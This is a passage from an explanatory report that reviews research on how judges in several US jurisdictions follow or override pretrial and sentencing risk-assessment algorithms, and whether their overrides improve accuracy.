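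Anwar and colleagues found no difference in recidivism between the defendants assigned to high followers and those assigned to low followers, who were stricter. If the stricter judges were detaining the right people, fewer of the defendants assigned to them should have reoffended. The study counted everyone assigned to a judge, not only the people released. Otherwise, a strict judge who released only the safest defendants would look successful even if most of the people she detained were harmless too. The comparison depends on the two groups of judges hearing similar defendants. If they did, the low followers detained many more people without any visible gain in safety, and their greater strictness looks more like noise than skill.

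The study does not show how the tool affected variation among judges. The judges who seldom followed the tool may have ignored it from the start while their colleagues moved toward its recommendations. Or the tool may have changed neither group, and the two were just as far apart before it arrived.

### Four boroughs and the Bronx

Lenient judges in New York City can easily appear to be following the city's risk tool, because it usually recommends release. The tool scores a defendant's chance of returning to court and gives the judge one of three recommendations: release the defendant on a promise to return, consider all options, or do not release on a promise alone. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on a promise for 88 percent of defendants. When it did, judges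 released the defendant on a promise in 83 percent of misdemeanor cases, 51 percent of nonviolent felonies and 30 percent of violent felonies.

The boroughs differed most over nonviolent felonies. Judges followed the release recommendation 72 percent of the time in the Bronx, 58 percent in Brooklyn, and between 39 and 43 percent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Goh and colleagues also compared all types of charge together, adjusting for the charges, the defendants' criminal histories and demographics, and the year. Bronx and Brooklyn judges still followed the recommendation most often, and Staten Island judges least often.

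In these figures, Bronx judges agreed with the tool most often, but they were also the most likely to override advice against release. Whatever the tool recommended, they released more people than judges elsewhere for most charges, but not for violent felonies. The simplest explanation is that Bronx judges are more lenient, and that they agree with the tool more often because it nearly always recommends release. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether judges considered the recommendations at all, and that the agreement may be largely coincidental. They also note that each borough has its own district attorney, whose requests may influence judges, so differences between boroughs are not purely differences between judges. Averages by borough also hide any disagreement among judges in the same courthouse.

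The city's figures show that Queens judges moved further from the citywide average between 2021 and 2023. In 2021, judges citywide followed release recommendations for 54 percent of nonviolent felonies and Queens judges for 50 percent, a gap of 4 points. By 2023, the rates were 50 percent citywide and 40 percent in Queens, a gap of 10 points. Queens judges also became less likely to follow release recommendations for violent felonies (from 38 to 27 percent) and misdemeanors (from 86 to 78 percent). Changes in judges, prosecutors or public mood may have caused the gap to widen, but the shared tool, which was in use throughout, did not prevent it.

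The evidence from Allegheny County is rougher. Its judges make about 1,700 bail decisions a month, and its pretrial office introduced a revalidated risk tool in October 2016 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020). The Abolitionist Law Center (2021), an advocacy group, later found that defendants were nearly five times as likely to have to post money bail with one group of judges as with another. Adjusting for a wide range of offenses hardly changed the ratio. If the center sorted judges by how often they had required money bail, chance will have exaggerated the difference, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

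The problem extends beyond bail. *Judging Risk* and Stevenson and Doleac both report that judges in Virginia very unevenly use the risk scores they receive to help decide which nonviolent offenders to spare from prison or jail.

### The missing before-and-after comparison

No bail study, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have estimated how much judges varied both before and after a court adopted a risk tool. The Harris County, RAND and Allegheny County studies and the ranking of Kentucky judges show that large differences persist among judges who have a tool or a recommendation. Stevenson's study measures changes in average release rates and in the differences between regions and racial groups, but not in the differences among judges. The Queens figures show a growing gap between places that already had the tool, not the effect of introducing one.

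Judges may therefore still differ after a tool has brought them closer together. If the gap between two judges was 60 points before a reform and is 40 points now, the tool may have helped a great deal. But a researcher with data only from after the reform couldn't distinguish this from a gap that had grown from 20 points to 40.

In many courts, it is hard to tell whether risk scores brought judges closer together. New York's Criminal Justice Agency has made release recommendations since the 1970s, so a comparison with judges who had no advice would need data from about half a century ago. The city revised its tool in late 2019, but a new state bail law and the pandemic followed within months. In Harris County, the consent decree ended the bail schedule and gave magistrates more discretion at the same time. If variation among them rose after 2019, the loss of the schedule would be the obvious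 explanation, whatever effect the recommendations had.

Kentucky is a better candidate because its new default took effect statewide in a single month, and the records Stevenson used identify individual judges and cover the periods before and after the change. A researcher could compare judges within the same county before and after June 2011, correct for sampling error, and see whether their rates of non-financial release had become more similar. The results might well differ for actual release. If a strict judge stopped demanding money only from defendants who could have paid it, her rate of non-financial release would move closer to her lenient colleagues' rates, but the same people would stay in jail.

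Analyzing the first few months separately from later years would also be important. Judges whose decisions became more alike in the summer of 2011 may have diverged again by 2013, since the average release rate had lost all of its initial gain by then.

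## Which recommendations do judges override, and for whom?

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan 2024) cites a national survey in which 79 percent of judges said they always or often decided in line with pretrial recommendations. But in Kentucky, the median judge overrode the release default in nearly two-thirds of cases. The survey wasn't limited to Kentucky, so both figures may be right, but neither shows which recommendations judges override.

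Overrides are selective when judges make them more often in some kinds of cases than in others. A judge might follow the advice for older defendants but not for teenagers, accept advice to detain but not advice to release, or override more often just after a notorious crime. Selective overrides make judges differ from one another when only some judges make an exception, or when each makes a different one. If every judge in a courthouse makes the same exception for teenagers, a teenager gets the same decision from all of them.

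A judge may override a recommendation because she has a goal that the score leaves out, fears blame, or is biased against some defendants, or because of how her court works. These causes overlap, and one can rarely tell from a single decision which of them led to the override, but they should produce different patterns across many decisions. Overrides caused by fear of blame should vary with publicity and elections, while a different goal should lead to the same exception at every level of risk. Bias should appear as differences in how the same judge treats similar defendants of different races. Local practice should make overrides cluster by county.

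### Adding advice without changing the scores

Kentucky's June 2011 law added release recommendations for defendants scoring below 14 without changing the scores, which makes it an unusually clean test of whether recommendations influence judges. The recommendation covered 90 percent of cases, but before the law judges had granted release without money bail in only 32 percent. Albright analyzed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offenses for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests.

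Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent among low- and moderate-risk defendants. It showed no similar increase among high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation.

Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff. Someone who scores 13 poses nearly the same risk as someone who scores 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. The judge also hears "moderate" for the first and "high" for the second, and defendants just above the cutoff more often have a felony record. Those differences existed before the law too, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap in release rates from the later one. Before June 2011, defendants just below the cutoff were released without money bail at a rate 6.5 percentage points higher than those just above it. Afterward, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase is about 40 percent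 of the 16 percent rate for defendants scoring 14.

Part of this increase might come from the risk levels, since the law also required judges to consider them and some judges may previously have ignored them. To check, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which implies that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 percent for these marginal cases. This estimate is less precise than it looks, because the study covers less than three months before the law.

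The effect also appears where the risk level could hardly have given judges new information. People charged with misdemeanors who scored zero had no criminal history, so judges could tell from the phone call that their risk was low. Judges were already releasing 66 percent of them without money bail, and the recommendation raised that rate by about 15 percentage points.

### Who takes the blame?

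Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge gets less of the blame because some of it passes to the legislature that recommended release.

In Albright's model, a judge compares the downsides of two choices. The downside of setting money bail is the chance that it leads to detention, multiplied by how much she minds detaining someone. The downside of release without money bail is the chance of misconduct, multiplied by the blame she expects for it. Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and she gives detention a weight of 2 and blame a weight of 10. The downside of money bail is then 1, so she releases anyone whose chance of misconduct is below 10 percent without it. If the recommendation reduces the weight of blame to 8, her limit rises to 12.5 percent.

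Protecting every judge equally would not necessarily make their limits more alike. A more lenient colleague who started with a limit of 20 percent would move to 25 percent, so the gap between the two judges' limits would grow from 10 percentage points to 12.5.

The Kentucky results fit this model, but also other explanations. Some judges may have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, and others may have wanted to avoid giving even a brief reason for an override. Albright's comparison is strong evidence that recommendations do more than convey risk levels, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason.

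Elections are a more direct test because they change how much a judge has to lose while the tool stays the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and pretrial misconduct changed little.

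The timing suggests that judges follow detention advice more often before an election because they fear blame, since a judge whose goals or beliefs about risk had changed would have no reason to change back after the vote. A court that monitored only adherence to that advice might have mistaken the change for growing trust in the algorithm. The change is also occasion noise, because a high-risk defendant's chance of release depends on the date. If judges on the same rota face election in different years, it will also make them differ from one another.

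Publicity may also matter outside election season. Albright cites an earlier finding by the same team that judges became harsher after police arrested a local defendant for a violent crime in an unrelated case.

Since 2001, Virginia has given judges risk scores for people convicted of sex offenses. A high score raises the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, while a low score leaves the range unchanged, so the tool can only recommend more severity. Yet Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that after the tool was introduced, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and their sentences fell by about 24 percent, which the tool's designers presumably did not expect.

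Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score as a second opinion. The tool only ranks offenders against one another and gives no probability of a new crime, so it is less likely that the judges were lenient because they had learned these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Sex offenders made up only 3 percent of the cases in the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

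Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, 44 percent of those assigned to pretrial hearings in four large urban courts, and found that they also used risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. This helped them manage heavy caseloads, public scrutiny, and a legal duty to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions. A judge who cites a high score when she detains someone, but ignores a low one that conflicts with her decision, is using the tool mainly to support a decision she would have made anyway. Interviews can show that judges reason this way, but not how often it changes an outcome.

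### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia also has a tool for nonviolent offenders, which it introduced statewide in 2002. It covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses for whom the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. If the person's score is low enough, a ticked box on the front of the file recommends diversion. Diversion means probation or another alternative to incarceration or, for someone facing prison, a shorter term in jail.

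The box influenced judges. People who scored just low enough to get it were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Still, judges diverted 44 percent of the people whose box was ticked. Stevenson and Doleac show in their shorter brief on the same reform that the strictest judges diverted around 20 percent and the most lenient almost 70 percent, with a median of about 40 percent.

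Virginia's judges also seem to have treated an empty box as advice. The tool could only recommend leniency, but overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall, because judges became stricter with people whose box was not ticked. In Kentucky, judges treated high-risk defendants with no recommendation much as before. This is probably because Kentucky judges already knew the risk levels, while Virginia judges received the box and the score together, so an empty box gave them new information about the defendant.

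The clearest pattern in Virginia's overrides is that judges are more lenient with young people. Being under 30 adds 13 points to a person's risk score, more than the 9 points added by five or more earlier terms in jail or prison. But Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert people under 23 than older people with the same score and recommended sentence. This held whether or not the risk assessment had recommended diversion.

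After judges began using the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. But according to Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed its advice.

A difference in goals between judges and the risk score explains this pattern better than a disagreement about risk. Judges have long known that young people reoffend more. But the law has long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, on the grounds that the young are more impulsive and less to blame. Every state has a separate justice system for minors, and some extend special treatment to people in their early twenties. The risk score includes age only as a predictor of crime, so a judge who diverts a 20-year-old despite a high score may agree with the score and still have a lawful reason to depart from it.

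Stevenson and Doleac also built their own measure of risk from court records, and it did not predict when judges would depart from the advice. This is further evidence that the judges had goals other than predicting risk more accurately, although they could still have been responding to facts missing from the records. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also conclude that the systematic departures suggest "alternative objectives."

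Judges were also more likely to divert women and unemployed people. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that they did so out of sympathy, such as concern about separating mothers from their children. Leniency toward young people has firmer legal support.

The same leniency is harder to justify at a bail hearing, where judges are legally supposed to consider only what is needed to bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. A young defendant's lesser blame has no obvious bearing on either. Stevenson and Doleac still expect that judges' reluctance to jail teenagers and young adults also affects bail decisions.

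The results on age are averages across judges, so they don't show whether judges were equally lenient toward young defendants. If they were, the state could build that leniency into its recommendations, and judges would have less need to override them. If only some judges were lenient, a 20-year-old's sentence would depend partly on which judge heard the case.

### Same score, different race

Among nonviolent offenders in Virginia with high risk scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. The difference was not statistically significant among those with low scores.

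Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. They then looked at the judges whose decisions changed most sharply at the cutoff, and who therefore seemed to respond most to the tool. In those judges' courts, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants', and their sentences grew by about 17 percent.

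Overrides explain only part of that increase. Black defendants also had higher risk scores on average, so white defendants with the same recommended sentence were 11 percentage points more likely to get the tick. That difference would have remained even if judges had followed the recommendations more closely. But judges also made exceptions for high-scoring white defendants more often than for high-scoring Black defendants, and this part of the increase looks like bias.

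The finding is tentative because the measure of which judges responded most is noisy and the increase in incarceration is only weakly significant. Stevenson and Doleac call it a red flag and hesitate to generalize from it, and the abstract of the published version does not mention race. *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, an article from Tulane University, reports a newer study in which judges also appeared to misapply an algorithm's advice depending on the defendant's race, even though the advice made their treatment of men and women more equal.

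In a March 2024 draft, Albright studies the racial gap that widened in Kentucky after the 2011 law by comparing Black and white defendants with the same risk scores. The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races were released without money bail at similar rates. Afterward, the rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants.

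Albright then let the estimated response to the law vary by judge. The racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75 percent, from 8 points to about 2, and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the difference therefore came from which judges heard the cases. A judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points weaker for every 10-point increase in the share of that judge's defendants who were Black.

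Albright's finding goes further than the regional pattern in Stevenson's earlier study of the reform, because Albright compares people with the same score and the same recommendation. It also suggests that the law made some groups of judges less alike. If Black and white defendants had similar chances of release before the law, judges in places with many Black defendants were probably about as lenient on average as judges elsewhere. They became relatively strict because they responded less to the same recommendation.

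The reason they responded less is less clear. Albright suggests that a recommendation may offer judges less political protection in racially mixed places. But in Kentucky, those places also tend to be more urban, and the link with race is no longer statistically significant after accounting for whether a county is rural. City judges may have had other reasons to ignore the default.

The result does not rule out bias either. A judge who is strict with everyone because most of her defendants are Black would treat her Black and white defendants alike, so a comparison within her own cases would not reveal the bias. Albright left the racial analysis out of the April 2025 version of the paper, and the current abstract does not mention race, so the racial figures deserve less weight than the main result on recommendations.

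### Local practice

A judge may override a recommendation to divert an offender from jail because her county lacks the alternatives that diversion requires, such as mental health treatment. She might have diverted the same person in another county. In Virginia, the share of low-risk offenders who received diversion ranged from about 15 percent in some counties to 72 percent in others. A lack of alternatives can't fully explain this variation, because Stevenson and Doleac found that diversion rates were also low in many of the most populous counties and followed no consistent regional pattern.

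Judges also do not always decide sentences alone. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the prosecution and defense often agree on a sentence before the judge sees the case. The judge can reject the agreement, but then another judge takes over. An apparent override by a judge may therefore reflect the local prosecutor's policy. Nobody completed the assessment in about 30 percent of the cases that seemed eligible for the nonviolent tool. Staff at the state's sentencing commission told Stevenson and Doleac that this was more likely when the two sides had already agreed on a sentence.

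Some overrides happen before the judge receives the score. Esthappan cites research in which court officers adjusted their answers on a risk assessment until the result matched their own view of the defendant. The records would then show a judge following the tool, even though an officer had in effect overridden it. Stevenson and Doleac looked for signs of this in Virginia, such as sudden changes in defendants' ages or criminal histories around the score cutoffs, and found none.

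Judges in the same state can also view the same tool very differently. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the nonviolent assessment, while 38 percent relied mainly on their own experience. One judge said, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges also seem to have used the tool less over time. They diverted 45 to 50 percent of low-risk offenders in the early years and 35 to 40 percent later.

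Judges in Pennsylvania almost entirely ignored a sentencing tool that the state rolled out in July 2020. The tool advises judges when to seek more information about a defendant, usually by ordering a presentence report. This background investigation can help identify people suited to an alternative sentence. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges from five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The judges called the tool "useless," "boring" and "a non-thing."

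Pruss explains the judges' indifference to the tool by features of the organizations around them. Counties already had different habits about presentence reports, and a court that orders one for nearly everyone, or almost no one, has little use for advice about when to order it. Judges were also poorly informed about the tool. Distrust of algorithms is a weaker explanation, because even strong supporters of risk assessment criticized the tool.

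The third reason was that the sentencing commission had removed the most controversial parts of the tool in response to years of public opposition. An earlier version showed judges the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The final version displays only "Additional Information" if the defendant is at low or high risk, and "NA" otherwise. A judge who sees "Additional Information" cannot tell whether the risk is low or high.

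Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview, and they were probably more familiar with risk tools than most of their colleagues. If even they ignored the tool, the judges who declined probably did too. The commission's own early analysis also found that the tool had no effect on sentencing. Most of the interviewed judges ignored the advice in every case rather than making exceptions for particular defendants. An outside review had predicted that the tool would reduce the differences between counties in how often judges order presentence reports, but those differences remained because judges ignored it.

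## Do judges' overrides correct the algorithm or add error?

An override corrects the algorithm if the judge is right about the defendant and the recommendation is wrong. To find out how often that happens, researchers need to know how defendants behave when released, but they can't observe this for defendants who stay in jail.

### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge hears 100 cases and releases 80 defendants, 12 of whom miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 15 percent. An algorithm that also released 80 people would release 70 of the same defendants, detain the other 10, and release 10 whom she detained. Of the 12 who missed court or were rearrested, 9 are among the 70 whom both would release and 3 are among the 10 whom only she released.

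Whether the algorithm would have done better than the judge depends on the 10 people whom the judge jailed but the algorithm would have released. The algorithm's misconduct rate would have been 9 in 80, or about 11 percent, if none of them had misbehaved, and 19 in 80, or about 24 percent, if all of them had. Its rate would have been lower than the judge's if fewer than three had misbehaved, but the court's records don't show how many would have, because all 10 were in jail.

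This is the selective labels problem ("label" is the machine-learning term for a recorded outcome). Assuming that the 10 detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk scores could make the algorithm look better than it is. The judge may have detained them for a good reason that the data leave out, such as a threat to a witness, in which case they would be riskier than their scores suggest.

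The missing outcomes can make it almost impossible to tell whether judges do better or worse than the algorithm. Without assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released, Angelova and colleagues could only place the share of judges in the mid-Atlantic city who did worse than the algorithm between 0 and 98 percent.

### What lenient judges reveal

They narrowed this range by using the city's rota, which gives judges on the same shift comparable defendants. If one judge releases everyone whose risk score is below some cutoff, the misconduct rate among those defendants is the group's true rate. Stricter judges on her shift would have seen about the same rate if they had also released everyone in the group, so her cases can be used to estimate the outcomes missing from theirs.

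When no judge releases everyone, researchers can extrapolate from the judges who come close to estimate what share of a group would misbehave if all were released. Suppose three judges release 80, 90 and 95 percent of a group, and 12, 13 and 13.5 percent of the people they release misbehave. A straight line through these points gives an estimate of 14 percent at a release rate of 100 percent. Angelova and colleagues fitted such lines to all the judges in their study. They estimated that 14.7 percent of all defendants would misbehave if released, and 13.8 percent of those the algorithm recommended releasing.

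They repeated this for a series of cutoffs, from one that releases just under 70 percent of defendants to one that releases everyone. This gave the misconduct rate that the algorithm would produce at each release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 75 percent of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 75 percent with the lowest scores.

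A judge may override the algorithm only because she is stricter than the tool's designers, so the comparison has to give the judge and the algorithm the same release rate. The misconduct rate among the defendants each would release can then differ only if she ranks defendants' risk differently. The comparison therefore sets aside level noise and tests the rankings behind pattern noise.

Even after a correction for sampling error, most of the estimates were too imprecise to rate individual judges reliably, so the study reports the share of judges who did better or worse than the algorithm.

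The extrapolation is the step most open to doubt. For example, fitting a curve instead of a straight line lowers the estimate for all defendants from 14.7 to 13.5 percent. But the main result held under several alternatives. In one, the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and allowed for the best and worst possible behavior among the remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90 percent in the main analysis.

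### Sixty-two judges against the algorithm

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 54 percent of recommendations to detain and 12 percent of recommendations to release. Overrides toward detention were still slightly more common than overrides toward release, because the tool recommended detention in only about 16 percent of cases. Judges did respond to the tool, as their release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detention.

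Defendants released by judges had a misconduct rate that was, on average, 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been had the algorithm chosen whom to release at the same release rates, an increase of about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. These figures come from the 2023 working paper. The abstract of the version that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 repeats the 90 and 10 percent figures and reports that most of the judges who did worse than the algorithm did no better than random.

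The comparison with random choice is the least certain of these results. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent of judges to nearly all of them. The estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is strong evidence that most did.

If a judge chose which defendants to release at random, 14.7 percent of those released would be expected to misbehave, whatever her release rate. The actual misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9 percent. Angelova and colleagues point out that the city could have lowered that rate by releasing everyone. But total misconduct would have risen from about 13 to nearly 15 cases per 100 defendants, because many more people would have been free.

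Misconduct rates also varied widely among judges. The rate for a judge at the 90th percentile was 6.6 percentage points higher than for one at the 10th. Although strict judges released fewer people, those they released misbehaved about as often as the people released by lenient judges.

These differences largely persisted over time, so they were not just luck. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges predicted from the earlier half to be 1 point worse than the algorithm were on average about 0.7 points worse in the later half. Assignment by rota therefore creates a lasting disadvantage for people who get a less skilled judge, separate from the effect of getting a strict one.

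### The same overrides with different results

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a low-skill group, who were at least 90 percent likely to be worse than the algorithm, and a high-skill group of everyone else. The high-skill group can therefore include a judge who is probably somewhat worse than the algorithm. Even so, the high-skill judges' misconduct rate was on average 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the low-skill judges' was 3.5 points higher.

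The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked similar in the data the algorithm uses. For example, both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was on probation or parole than one with the same score who was not.

A court that monitored only override rates could not distinguish judges whose overrides prevent misconduct from judges whose overrides do not. Suppose two judges each detain 12 of the 100 people whom the algorithm recommends releasing. The first judge detains 12 people who would have missed court, and the second detains 12 who would have turned up. Their override rates are the same, but only the first judge has prevented any misconduct. Variation in adherence among judges therefore measures disagreement with the tool, and a court can learn little from it about which judges to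 trust.

Judges' experience, gender, race, political affiliation, having a law degree and having worked as a prosecutor did not predict skill either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but with 62 judges and so many characteristics tested, this result could easily be a coincidence.

To find out what separated the groups, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the information the algorithm also had. They then estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the judges had always decided as predicted. It would have been almost the same for both groups, and slightly higher than under the algorithm. But the high-skill judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than their predicted ones would have, while the low-skill judges' actual decisions led to more.

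This suggests that high-skill judges are better at using private information. When they depart from their usual policy, they tend to have noticed something that matters, whereas low-skill judges who do so mostly add noise. It is less clear what the high-skill judges notice. Judges in this city generally decide from a written report, yet adding facts from that report to the model, such as homelessness or a warning from the pretrial officer, improved its predictions of good decisions only slightly. About 2.5 of the low-skill judges' 3.5 extra points of misconduct came from decisions that even this fuller model could not explain.

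The report shows some differences in what the judges paid attention to. Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicts misconduct well. Low-skill judges were more likely to release people with a warning from the pretrial officer or a charge of violence against an adult, both of which predict misconduct.

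Low-skill judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same risk score. Money bail requires a judge to guess what a defendant can afford, and the report contains nothing about the defendant's finances. If the judge guesses wrong, a risky defendant may pay and leave while a safe one stays in jail. High-skill judges more often required supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim. If these conditions prevent misconduct, some of the judges' apparent skill in choosing whom to release may come from setting effective conditions.

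Low-skill judges also reacted more to recent events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, they lowered their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though a different judge had usually released that person and the case revealed little about the next defendant. High-skill judges hardly changed their release rate.

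Across all the judges, release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift. The extra detentions mainly affected non-white defendants and people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. The misconduct rate among released defendants barely changed, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out some benefit. The temporary rise in detentions is occasion noise that affected defendants through judges' overrides.

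The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about how they decide whether to set money bail. High-skill judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and low-skill judges to race. Few judges answered, and people don't always know or admit what influences them, but the answers fit the court records.

### Is misconduct the right yardstick?

Counting misconduct can make a judge look unskilled when she is pursuing a different goal. For example, she may release a mother despite knowing that the risk is high, because jail would leave the children without a parent. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that choosing which outcome to predict, and how to measure accuracy, is a value judgment. Manchanda and colleagues also note that accuracy may not be a court's most important goal.

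Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city gives bail judges only one goal, limiting misconduct, and that the court explicitly tells them so. A judge who releases a risky defendant out of sympathy therefore fails at the task the law sets her, even if her motive is admirable.

The law still lets judges care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. A judge who worries about violence but not about missed court dates could look unskilled if the analysis counts both equally. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and then weighted each offense by its estimated cost to society. With the weights, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before.

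The results also don't seem to come from judges breaking the rules to favor certain defendants. If they did, judges should do about as well as the algorithm when choosing among defendants of the same kind. But at least 74 percent of judges did worse within every group the researchers defined by race, age, education and severity of the charge. The judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, so the low-skill judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

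These checks make it unlikely that different goals explain most of the gap, but they don't account for goals related to employment and family responsibilities, which vary within every group in the study. The comparison also treats all detained defendants as interchangeable, so it gives a judge no credit for releasing someone who would lose a job or a home if detained. A judge who decides carefully may still look no better than random, because the comparison measures only how well her decisions predict misconduct.

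The reply also depends on local law. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that some jurisdictions tell judges to weigh the risks of missed court dates and new crimes together with other factors, while New York's law focuses on missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues accept that their method is hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may pursue several goals at once. Virginia's judges, who were lenient with young offenders despite their high scores, could fail this test without making any mistakes about risk.

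### Parole officers in Georgia

Parole officers in Georgia can also override an algorithm that recommends standard, high or specialized supervision based on a score from 1 to 10. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 parolees with scores near the boundaries between these levels. Parolees whose officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be rearrested within three years. Milder supervision than recommended made no clear difference to rearrests.

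This result may not show that the officers' judgment adds something, because the study mainly compares parolees who received an override with those who did not, and officers chose whom to override. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers pick riskier people for stricter supervision, so the true benefit should be larger than their estimate. Their data make this doubtful, because the parolees who received stricter supervision were older and had fewer earlier arrests for felonies, drug offenses and property crimes, although they had more for violence. These parolees may have been less likely to be arrested again whatever the officer did.

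According to the study, officers were assigned at random. If so, a more convincing test would compare all parolees assigned to officers who often override with all those assigned to officers who rarely do, because the two groups should be alike. As it stands, the study is weak evidence that overrides help.

### A randomized trial in Dane County

Randomizing whether the judge sees the advice prevents officers or judges from choosing the comparison group. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived. If the number was even, the judge received a printout with the defendant's scores on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and a recommendation based on the county's own table. If it was odd, the judge got no printout. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's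 ties to the community.

The judge's main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no payment. Imai and colleagues analyzed 1,891 cases from the first year and found little overall effect on decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the judge's decisions in the same cases with the recommendations, including those the judge never saw. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in their study.

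| | Judge without the printout | Judge with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds, as a share of all cases | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond despite a cash bail recommendation | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Cash bail despite a signature bond recommendation | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The judge gave almost exactly the same share of defendants a signature bond with and without the printout, but the advice slightly changed who received one. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation about 75 percent of the time with the printout and about 70 percent of the time without it, so the advice accounts for only 5 to 6 percentage points of the agreement.

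Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether the changes made decisions more accurate. They counted two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who would misbehave, and cash bail for someone who would not. Because of the selective labels problem, the second error can't be observed in individual cases, but randomization makes it possible to estimate how the printout changed its frequency. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the printout, 550 defendants receive a signature bond and behave well. With it, only 540 do. Because the cases were divided at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. The printout group therefore has about 10 more people who received cash bail they didn't need.

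By this method, the printout had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. When the judge's decisions differed from the recommendation, they seemed no more accurate with the printout than without it. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, which would have widened an existing gap between the sexes.

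The algorithm alone did not decide any defendant's case in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range of possible results for how accurate its recommendations would have been on their own. Even so, the recommendations would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, and they would have been less accurate overall at identifying who would be arrested for a violent crime. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024 that newer models have long since overtaken, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same inputs as the PSA.

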